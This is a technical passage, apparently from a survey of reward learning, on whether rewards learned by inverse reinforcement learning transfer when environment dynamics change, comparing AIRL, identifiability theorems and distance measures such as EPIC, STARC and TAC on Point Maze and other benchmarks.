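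We can construct such a reward for the button. Let x and y be the learned rewards for reaching X and Y. The training data require only that (x + y)/2 = 1. If pressing later always leads to Y, its expected reward is y, which is −100 if we choose y = −100 and x = 102. Even a tiny change in T is enough. If the probability of Y rises from 50% to 51%, x = 101 and y = −99 give an expected reward of 1 in training but −1 afterwards.

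The theorem describes which rewards the data rule out, not which rewards an algorithm is likely to learn. An algorithm biased toward small numbers would choose x = y = 1 rather than 101 and −99. That choice is correct if the true rewards are 1 and 1 but wrong if they are 2 and 0, so transfer depends on whether the algorithm's bias happens to suit the task.

Bounding the rewards also weakens the conclusion for small changes in T. If all rewards lie between −2 and 2, moving one percentage point of probability from X to Y changes the expected reward of pressing by at most 0.04. The theorem's large errors therefore require either a large change in T or very large rewards that cancel almost exactly in training.

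Another response is to keep all the rewards that fit the data. Metelli and colleagues studied this approach in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), they were the first to analyse how much data an algorithm exploring the environment needs to estimate the whole set of rewards that make an expert optimal. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues added a lower bound on the data that any method needs when it can query a simulator.

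Keeping the set makes the uncertainty visible before anyone deploys an agent. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2, the Boltzmann expert's data allow any value of y in this range. An engineer who learns that the button is wearing out can then see that pressing may be worth more or less than waiting, and ask the expert. Until the expert answers, the agent still needs a reward to act on. Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives a way to select one that is robust to the remaining ambiguity.

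### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the true and learned rewards both ignore the next state, S'-redistribution is no longer possible. Shaping then becomes a problem, although it is harmless under any dynamics in the form that Ng and colleagues studied. In that form, the shaping term uses the potential of the state that the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on s and a can contain only the average potential under the training dynamics:

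r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE_T[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

When the transition dynamics T change, the learned reward still contains the average taken under the old dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) argues that this is why learned rewards often fail under new dynamics.

For example, take the row of states A, B and C with the actions left, stay and right. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in A and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the algorithm learns the advantage function of the optimal policy, which is the true reward shaped with the best achievable return from each state. This learned reward is 0 for moving left from any state. In B, it is −0.9 for staying and −1.71 for moving right.

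Now suppose someone reverses the motor's wiring, so that "left" moves the agent right. Choosing "left" still has a learned reward of 0, the highest available, so an agent that starts in B goes to C and stays there. Its true return is 0, but it could have earned 9 by choosing "right". The learned reward encodes the expert's actions, not where the expert wanted to go. Its STARC distance from the true reward under the training dynamics is 0, while the EPIC distance, with equal weight on all combinations, is 0.59.

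Fu and colleagues showed that AIRL, the adversarial method behind two of the learned rewards in Point Maze, learns exactly this advantage function if its reward can depend freely on states and actions. They therefore split the learned function into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

During training, h absorbs the shaping, and the developer keeps only g for the new environment. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, g matches the true reward up to a constant. In small random environments, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version that could depend on actions recovered a shaped one.

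Their Theorem 5.1 requires the training dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect all states. The proof starts from two state-only rewards that lead to the same policy, which can differ only by γE_T[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential function. Because both rewards depend only on the state, this difference cannot depend on the action, so every action in s must lead to the same average potential at the next state. If transitions are deterministic, all states reachable from s in one step must then have equal potentials. The chains extend this equality to every state, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

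A chessboard shows why the condition matters. Suppose the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between white and black squares. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could add 1 on every white square and subtract 0.9 on every black one. From a given starting square, these additions have the same discounted total for all policies, so we cannot detect them from the expert's behaviour. If the agent can later stand still, it can collect the extra 1 at every step by staying on a white square. Letting the expert stand still during training would link white squares to black ones and rule this reward out.

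When outcomes are random, the condition is not enough, because equal averages do not imply equal potentials. In an example with two states, 0 and 1, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The condition holds because the agent can reach either state from anywhere. But actions make no difference, so an expert who wants to be in state 1 behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it, even though their rewards are opposites and both depend only on the state.

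Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because shaping that uses the actual next state also preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics, and the shaped reward depends on the next state. The theorem is still a useful warning about rewards that contain the training dynamics.

A state-only reward also cannot express goals that involve actions, such as the penalty on acceleration in PointMass. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL to imitate an expert without changing T, restricting the reward to states made little difference on three of four tasks. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

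### Training under two sets of dynamics

Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve ambiguity left by the first. If an expert also demonstrates the worn button, which always leads to Y, an observer can infer that y = 1. Since x and y average 1 in the original environment, x must also be 1.

Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics determine a reward of the form R(s, a) up to a constant, if the observer knows both experts' policies perfectly and the experts maximise return plus an entropy bonus. In the ten-by-ten grid, such a reward has 399 unknown numbers apart from the constant, and each environment supplies up to 300 constraints on them. If the reward can also depend on the next state, there are 39,900 unknown numbers apart from harmless shaping, so an observer needs at least 133 environments. The two-environment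 results therefore depend on the assumption that the next state does not affect the reward once the state and action are given.

They also rest on perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows what can go wrong without it. Its example adds a second environment to the two states in which actions make no difference. In the second environment, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β (unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model). For any β above zero, perfect knowledge of both experts' policies would determine the reward up to a constant. But if β is small, both experts are still nearly optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward, and a finite set of demonstrations may not reveal the difference. In a third environment,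 where actions control the next state, the opposite reward leads the agent away from the state it should seek.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. The shaping terms that one environment leaves undetermined form a subspace of the space of all rewards R(s, a). The two environments' subspaces can be compared using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two planes. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because no environment's data can determine a constant added to every reward. The next smallest, θ₂, measures how well the two environments together determine the rest of the reward.

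If each expert's regret under the learned reward is at most ε̂, their Theorem 3.10 bounds the regret of the learned reward's optimal policy under any dynamics:

regret ≤ ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

Regret here includes the entropy bonus, and η and σ are constants that depend on the bonus and the task. When θ₂ falls from 90 to 10 degrees, the bound becomes about 66 times as large, so two training environments that hardly differ are little better than one.

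In the proof, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measure the distance between two rewards after removing the shaping that a given T leaves undetermined. With the entropy bonus, regret under that T lies between two constant multiples of this distance squared. As with STARC, the distance has to use the T of the environment where the agent will work. A distance that removes only constants is at least as large as this one for every T, so it can bound regret from above under unseen dynamics.

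Like EPIC's bound, this one has constants that make it far too loose for practical use. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the experts must be very close to optimal under the learned reward before the theorem guarantees much. In their 2024 experiments on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and they then tested the learned reward with a south wind or with rearranged controls. Stronger winds increased θ₂ and, as predicted, improved transfer.

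With a single training environment, similarity to the new environment helps. Theorem 3.11 bounds the regret by the larger of two terms. One depends on the expert's regret under the learned reward, and the other on D² sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the algorithm considers. This is compatible with the discouraging theorem by Skalse and colleagues because their theorem allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state, while here D limits the rewards' size and they do not depend on the next state.

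A developer can compute these angles from the transition probabilities alone, before collecting any demonstrations, to judge whether the planned training environments could support transfer. After training, a distance such as EPIC can measure how far a particular learned reward is from a reference reward, if one is available.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it matters which environments the expert works in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose from a list of available dynamics. The algorithm first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

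Their bound on the regret in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. Only adding environments with new dynamics can reduce this second term; more demonstrations or a better choice among the available environments cannot.

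In 2026, Villin and colleagues tested this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten dynamics and was then evaluated on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" lists, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two dynamics, while in the "unevenly different" lists, some pairs were much more alike than others.

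| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase in turn | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| All dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Expert's policy copied under one set of dynamics | 15.1 | 20.0 |

On the evenly different lists, most of the improvement came from using several dynamics, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more on the unevenly different lists. The last two rows show that a reward does not necessarily transfer better than a policy. With data from one environment, training a new policy on the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's old behaviour.

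A second test used lists of 100 mazes with three goals of different value. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking them in order with 100. The mazes chosen were often ones in which walls blocked every goal. Demonstrations in these mazes were still useful, because the expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

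The method has so far worked only in small environments where the algorithm can compute optimal policies exactly. It also assumes that the reward depends on states and actions through known features, and that the expert's tendency to make mistakes is known. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the expert is imperfect, with an additional error proportional to the expert's regret. The guarantees require the initial phase in which the algorithm takes the environments in turn, although their experiments gave better results without it.

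## Distances and retraining compared in changed environments

EPIC's regret bound is too loose to show which distances are a problem after the dynamics change, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Gleave and colleagues ran one in 2020 by moving the wall in Point Maze.

### Moving the wall in Point Maze

The two versions of the maze differ only in the position of the wall. A policy trained in the original maze runs into the wall in the changed one, so an agent can't succeed by repeating its old route.

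Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in the original maze and computed their distances using only transitions from that maze. They trained Regress on ten million labelled time steps, Pref on five million steps split into short stretches for comparison, and the two AIRL rewards on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so they trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which biases the comparison in AIRL's favour. They designed the fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to be misleading.

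They then trained new policies on every reward in each maze, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each policy for a million time steps and repeated the training with nine random seeds. The table gives the mean return under the ground-truth reward, next to the EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return in the original maze | Return in the changed maze |
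|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on the ground truth, Regress or Pref did well in both mazes, and policies trained on the other three rewards did badly in both. The distances under mixed coverage separate these two groups, with the first at most 0.057 from the ground truth and the second at least 0.397 from it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a low distance predicts a high return even in an unseen environment.

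This is encouraging but limited evidence. The ground truth is at distance zero from itself by definition, which leaves five rewards to test. A random ordering of these five would have a one in ten chance of putting the two good ones first.

The distances also give little information about the order within each group. Gleave and colleagues don't report the rank correlation between closeness to the ground truth and return in the changed maze, but one can calculate it from their table. It is 0.60 under mixed coverage, and a random ordering of six rewards would do at least as well about 12% of the time. It is 0.09 under random coverage and zero under the expert's transitions. Mirage causes most of the drop, because its distance from the ground truth is very small under both of these distributions.

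A distance probably could not have predicted the differences in return among the three good rewards. Pref is the farthest of the three from the ground truth, yet its policies had the highest return in the changed maze. Their 95% interval runs from −5.2 to −4.9, compared with −7.1 to −5.8 for policies trained on the ground truth. No policy can beat an optimal one under the ground truth, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum when it trained on the true reward. Differences of one or two points may therefore reflect how well training went.

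Two of the bad rewards led to similar losses despite having very different distances from the ground truth. The state-and-action AIRL reward has a distance of 0.894, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.60 with the ground truth, while Mirage has a correlation of +0.69. Policies trained on either reward lost about 22 points in the changed maze.

NPEC and ERC did no worse than EPIC under mixed coverage. Both separated the same groups, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.60 respectively. Gleave and colleagues report that all three distances predict the returns, but they favor EPIC because it is reliable and less sensitive to coverage.

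### Retraining in the original maze

Retraining only in the original maze would have led an evaluator to the same conclusions. Returns there split the rewards into the same two groups, and they have a rank correlation of 0.71 and an ordinary correlation of 0.99 with returns in the changed maze. The ordinary correlation for the mixed-coverage distance is −0.88. With six rewards in two clusters, these differences don't show that retraining predicts better than EPIC, but they give no reason to think that EPIC is better.

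The experiment shows that EPIC can detect bad rewards without training a policy, but not that it can detect bad rewards that retraining misses. EPIC was designed to detect rewards that pass the retraining test in the original environment but fail in a changed one, as in the example with states A, B and C. No reward in this experiment passed in the original maze and then failed in the changed one. Retraining was also the safer test for Mirage, which would have passed EPIC under two of the three coverage distributions.

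The way the maze was changed may explain why no such reward was found. The goal stayed in the same place, so a reward that is accurate throughout the maze works wherever the wall is. Regress and Pref had learned from transitions spread over much of the maze, and the other three rewards had errors large enough to mislead an agent whichever position the wall was in.

Gleave and colleagues also saved intermediate versions of the rewards during learning, computed their distances under mixed coverage, and trained a policy on each one. The curves for distance and regret closely track each other. Regress and Pref improve quickly, while the AIRL rewards improve slowly and erratically. This adds many rewards to the comparison, but successive versions from one run are not independent, and most of the change is again from a bad reward to a good one.

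Later studies of DARD (by Wulfe and colleagues), STARC and SRRD did not measure returns after a change in dynamics, so any advantage of these distances over EPIC under new dynamics is untested.

### Good policies from bad rewards

AIRL trains a policy along with the reward, and these policies did well in the original maze. Their returns were −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the version with actions, about as good as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, respectively. An evaluator who judged the rewards by the policies trained alongside them would have approved both rewards.

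Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions those policies make but not on the different transitions a new policy makes. This fits how AIRL works. As its policy improves, it stops visiting much of the maze, so AIRL stops correcting the reward there. A new policy starts with random moves and soon reaches those areas, where the reward can mislead it. The reward fails to transfer even though the maze and the starting state are unchanged.

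Poor training could also explain the low returns. Gleave and colleagues report returns under the ground truth but not under the learned rewards, so readers can't compare the learned returns of the good and bad policies, as Tien and colleagues later did. Two other observations suggest that the rewards caused the low returns. The EPIC distances, which don't depend on PPO, are large. The nine policies trained on the state-only reward also had almost identical returns, which would be surprising if only some of the training runs had gone wrong.

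### Conflicting results for AIRL

Fu and colleagues, who developed AIRL, had reported much better transfer in 2017. Their first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which any action in one state earned a reward of 1. They learned a reward under one set of transition probabilities and trained a new policy on it under another. A reward that depended only on the state led to optimal performance, while one that could also depend on the action led to a policy only slightly better than random.

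The second test was the maze that Gleave and colleagues later used. The agent had to pass the wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Over five runs, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Policies trained on the state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and made it crawl on its hind legs. Their average return was 130, about 40% of the 316 reached by policies trained on the ground-truth reward. A policy copied directly from the healthy robot scored −59. Fu and colleagues describe their rewards as leading to "optimal or near-optimal behavior" after transfer, which fits the results in the small environments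 better than the result for the disabled robot.

The state-only reward therefore worked in the changed maze in 2017 but led to a return of −22.7 there in 2020. The later failure was in learning the reward rather than in transferring it, because that reward had already failed in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation of AIRL and trained policies with PPO, while Fu and colleagues used an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation. No experiment has isolated which difference mattered, and because AIRL's results vary so much, the discrepancy could also have been due to chance.

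The 2020 result doesn't contradict the theorem on state-only rewards either. The theorem concerns a reward that fully explains the expert's behaviour, and the reward a neural network learns after limited training may be far from that. Restricting a reward to states rules out one source of failure, but an evaluator still has to check the reward that a particular run produced.

The action-dependent rewards in the random environments are closer to the missing case in the Point Maze experiment. The study predates EPIC and gives no distances, but in the earlier example with the reversed motor, a reward of this kind had an EPIC distance of 0.59. An evaluator using EPIC would therefore probably have noticed a problem with these rewards as well. Testing this would take little computation, because both the distance and the regret can be calculated exactly in an environment with 16 states.

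### Choosing skills by EPIC distance

EPIC has another use, in skill discovery, that gives some evidence on how distance relates to return. In skill discovery, an agent practises without a task. Each skill has a code (a list of numbers), and a neural network scores how well each transition matches the code. The agent's policy takes the code as an input and learns to maximise the score. Each code therefore defines a reward function and has a policy trained on it.

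The usual way to pick a skill for a new task is to try several in the environment. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, instead picked the skill code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance to the task's reward. Their search evaluates both rewards on states drawn uniformly from the robot's workspace. It requires the task's reward function but no steps in the environment.

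The table compares the return of the chosen skill before further training, averaged over three seeds. The first two methods both sample codes, keep the best and sample again near them. One ranks codes by EPIC distance and the other by the return in trial runs.

| Task | Chosen by EPIC distance | Chosen by trial runs | Random skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 87.8 | 16.7 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 75.4 | 51.5 |
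| Move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Turn on a light | 182 | 208 | 53.7 |

Choosing by distance did about as well as choosing by trial runs, and far better than choosing at random. The result also depended on how distance was measured. In a separate comparison, choosing by EPIC distance gave a return of 21.0, while choosing by plain L1 and L2 distance gave 8.7 and 7.9. Adeniji and colleagues also plotted return against EPIC distance for many skills in a task of reaching a goal on a plane, and found a strong negative correlation. The skills with the smallest distances took the agent to the goal, and those with the largest took it in the opposite direction.

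These results show that small EPIC distances can accompany high returns across a large family of learned rewards. The setting is favourable to EPIC, though, because choosing the best of many skills requires only a rough ranking and each reward already has a policy that optimises it fairly well. Most tasks also had the same dynamics as during practice.

The exception is a set of block-pushing tasks with obstacles, including a barrier that was absent during practice. In these tasks, the agent used a sequence of skills, one for each waypoint on the way to the goal. The table gives returns for two ways of searching by EPIC distance and for trial runs of different sequences.

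| Task | EPIC, gradient descent | EPIC, sampling | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, two waypoints | 57.5 | 49.0 | 65.5 |
| Barrier, three waypoints | 88.2 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Tunnel, two waypoints | 49.1 | 40.8 | 52.2 |
| Tunnel, three waypoints | 35.7 | 58.4 | 14.5 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the scores are 57.6, 49.1 and 49.4. With three seeds and standard errors of up to 22, no method clearly wins. The results are also weak evidence about changed dynamics, because Adeniji and colleagues supplied a separate reward for each waypoint. The waypoints already lead around the barrier, so the tasks didn't test whether the EPIC distance can predict the barrier's effect.

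### Comparing the order of trajectories

EPIC requires a reference reward that a computer can query. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a measure that requires only a person's rankings, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the evaluator checks whether the reward's returns put each pair in the same order. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

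TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a person ranks three trajectories, which stay in states A, B and C respectively, and prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward that swaps B and C agrees on two pairs and disagrees on one, so its TAC is 1/3. If A is out of reach and the evaluator uses only the other two trajectories, the TAC is −1. As with EPIC, the mistake shows only if the evaluator includes both B and C in the comparison.

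Like ERC, TAC compares returns, so potential shaping can distort it when the starting states differ. But TAC uses only the order of the returns. It also tests the discount factor together with the reward, while EPIC assumes that both rewards have the same discount factor.

Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient for distributions over trajectories as well as for single trajectories, and the choice matters for transfer. In the earlier button example, the true reward is 1 for X or Y, the learned reward is 2 for X and 0 for Y, and both give 0.5 for waiting. If a person compares pressing in general with waiting in general, the learned reward ranks them the same way as the person and the TAC is 1. If the person compares single outcomes, the learned reward also ranks X above waiting, but it ranks Y below waiting and X above Y, which the person ranks equally. The TAC is then 0. Only the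 second comparison shows that the learned reward will fail if the button wears out and always leads to Y.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses TAC to compare rewards from five learning methods with the environment's own reward, on trajectories from training in three simulated control tasks. The method it introduces, R4, has the highest coefficient in two tasks, with 0.72 for a walking robot and 0.63 for a standing humanoid. In the third, a running robot, R4 reaches 0.60 and an older method, PEBBLE, reaches 0.88. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.72 means that the two rewards put 86% of trajectory pairs in the same order. These coefficients measure agreement on behaviour seen during training, so they are no more informative about new dynamics than a test on held-out data.

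### Rewards written by language models

Engineers now also have language models write reward functions as code. A program then trains a policy on each candidate, reports the results to the language model and asks for a better version. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares several such methods on simulated robots. Its appendix reports how the EPIC distance between the generated reward and each benchmark's own reward changes over five rounds, for four methods with ten seeds each.

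The language models' rewards were much closer to the benchmark's than random rewards were. On ten manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, three methods had average distances of about 0.2 and the fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four movement tasks, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. Further rounds generally didn't bring the rewards closer. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and manipulation task and rose significantly in ten.

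The distance also failed to predict how well the trained policies performed. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and 0.08 on the movement tasks, although it reached −0.4 or 0.4 on individual tasks. This looks like a serious failure for EPIC, since the policies acted in the same environment that supplied the transitions.

Limited coverage may be part of the explanation. All 1,024 transitions for each distance came from a competent policy. Similar coverage also hid Mirage's flaw in Point Maze. A policy in training passes through many states that a competent policy never visits, and these distances contain little information about the rewards in those states.

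The benchmark score also depends on how easily a policy can learn from a reward, which EPIC deliberately ignores. Each policy had a limited number of training steps, so a reward with helpful hints could score higher than an equivalent reward without them, even though the EPIC distance between the two is zero. On most of the manipulation tasks, the methods already scored close to the maximum, so there were few real differences to predict. The comparison also included only the best reward from each round. A distance that separates good rewards from very bad ones, as in Point Maze, may still be useless for ranking rewards already selected by retraining.

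Closeness to the benchmark's reward is not always desirable either. In the same study, two authors rated videos of the trained robots. For a simulated humanoid meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at distance zero from such a benchmark reward would have the same fault.

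The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as general tools, but applying them to reward models that score a language model's answers takes some care. The starting state, which is the user's question, usually changes, while the dynamics hardly do, since each chosen word is just added to the text. When a reward model is trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, adding any constant to all the scores for that question leaves the comparisons unchanged. If these constants vary a lot between questions, a plain correlation over all answers can give a large distance between two equivalent reward models, just as random starting states distort ERC. Subtracting the average score for each question before computing the correlation would remove this problem.

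### An experiment that would settle the question

In the example with states A, B and C and true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, every learned reward that ranks A first passes the retraining test, including those that fail once A is out of reach. EPIC separates the rewards that fail from those with the correct order, as its designers intended, because all the failing rewards are more than 0.26 from the true reward and all the correctly ordered ones are closer.

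This depends on the even spacing of the true rewards. If they are 2, 0.2 and 0, a learned reward can swap B and C at a distance of 0.05, while another with the correct order can be 0.46 away, so no distance threshold separates correct orders from incorrect ones. The mistake also matters less, because B and C are almost equally good. An evaluator cannot tell from theory alone which situation is more like the rewards that people actually learn.

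A decisive experiment would need many learned rewards that pass retraining in their original environment, some of which fail when the environment changes. The Point Maze experiment had only two learned rewards that passed, and both passed again after the change. Researchers could increase the number by including methods with known weaknesses under new dynamics, such as AIRL with rewards that depend on actions, and by training on data in which a spurious feature always accompanies the true goal. Hand-made traps like Mirage would be less useful because their makers already know where the flaw is.

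A study would need about 85 independent rewards that pass in the original environment to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between distance and regret at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.5, about 30 would be enough. Rewards that share a learning method or a dataset tend to share errors, so a study would need more of them in practice.

The changes to the dynamics should include some that alter what the agent ought to do, not just its route. Examples are closing off the best state, making actions less reliable, opening a passage that was closed in training, or reversing a control. A separate team should choose the changes after the evaluators have fixed their coverage distribution. Otherwise the evaluators could pick transitions that expose the errors that matter under those changes.

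Each method would then have to predict regret from what is available before the change. The candidates are:

- retraining in the original environment;
- retraining in several altered versions of it, with the alterations chosen in advance;
- EPIC with random and with mixed coverage;
- DARD, SRRD and STARC with the old dynamics;
- TAC on trajectories from the original environment;
- error on held-out data.

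STARC with the new dynamics could serve as a reference for how well a distance can perform when the evaluator knows the change. All the other methods should get the same amount of computation. On PointMass, computing a precise set of EPIC distances took about half as long as training the policies, so the same computation might instead be enough to retrain in one or two altered environments with fewer seeds.

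The study should start in small grids, where a computer can find the optimal policy for each reward exactly and a low return can't be due to poor training. If the study then moves to simulated robots, the researchers should train policies on the ground-truth reward as a control and compare the returns of good and bad policies under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did. They should also report regret as a share of the range between the best and worst achievable returns, to make results comparable across environments.

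The most informative result would be the correlation between distance and regret among only the rewards that pass in the original environment. A correlation over all rewards can be high just because the worst ones have large distances, and retraining can identify those too. If EPIC still predicts regret among the rewards that pass, it provides information that ordinary retraining can't. But if retraining in altered environments predicts regret equally well on the same budget, an evaluator who can simulate plausible changes has little reason to use a distance.

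When two rewards differ by S'-redistribution, STARC computed with the old dynamics should miss the errors. EPIC should detect them, but it should also raise false alarms over transitions that remain impossible after the dynamics change. The frequency of misses and false alarms depends on the rewards and on the changes, and the experiment would have to count both.
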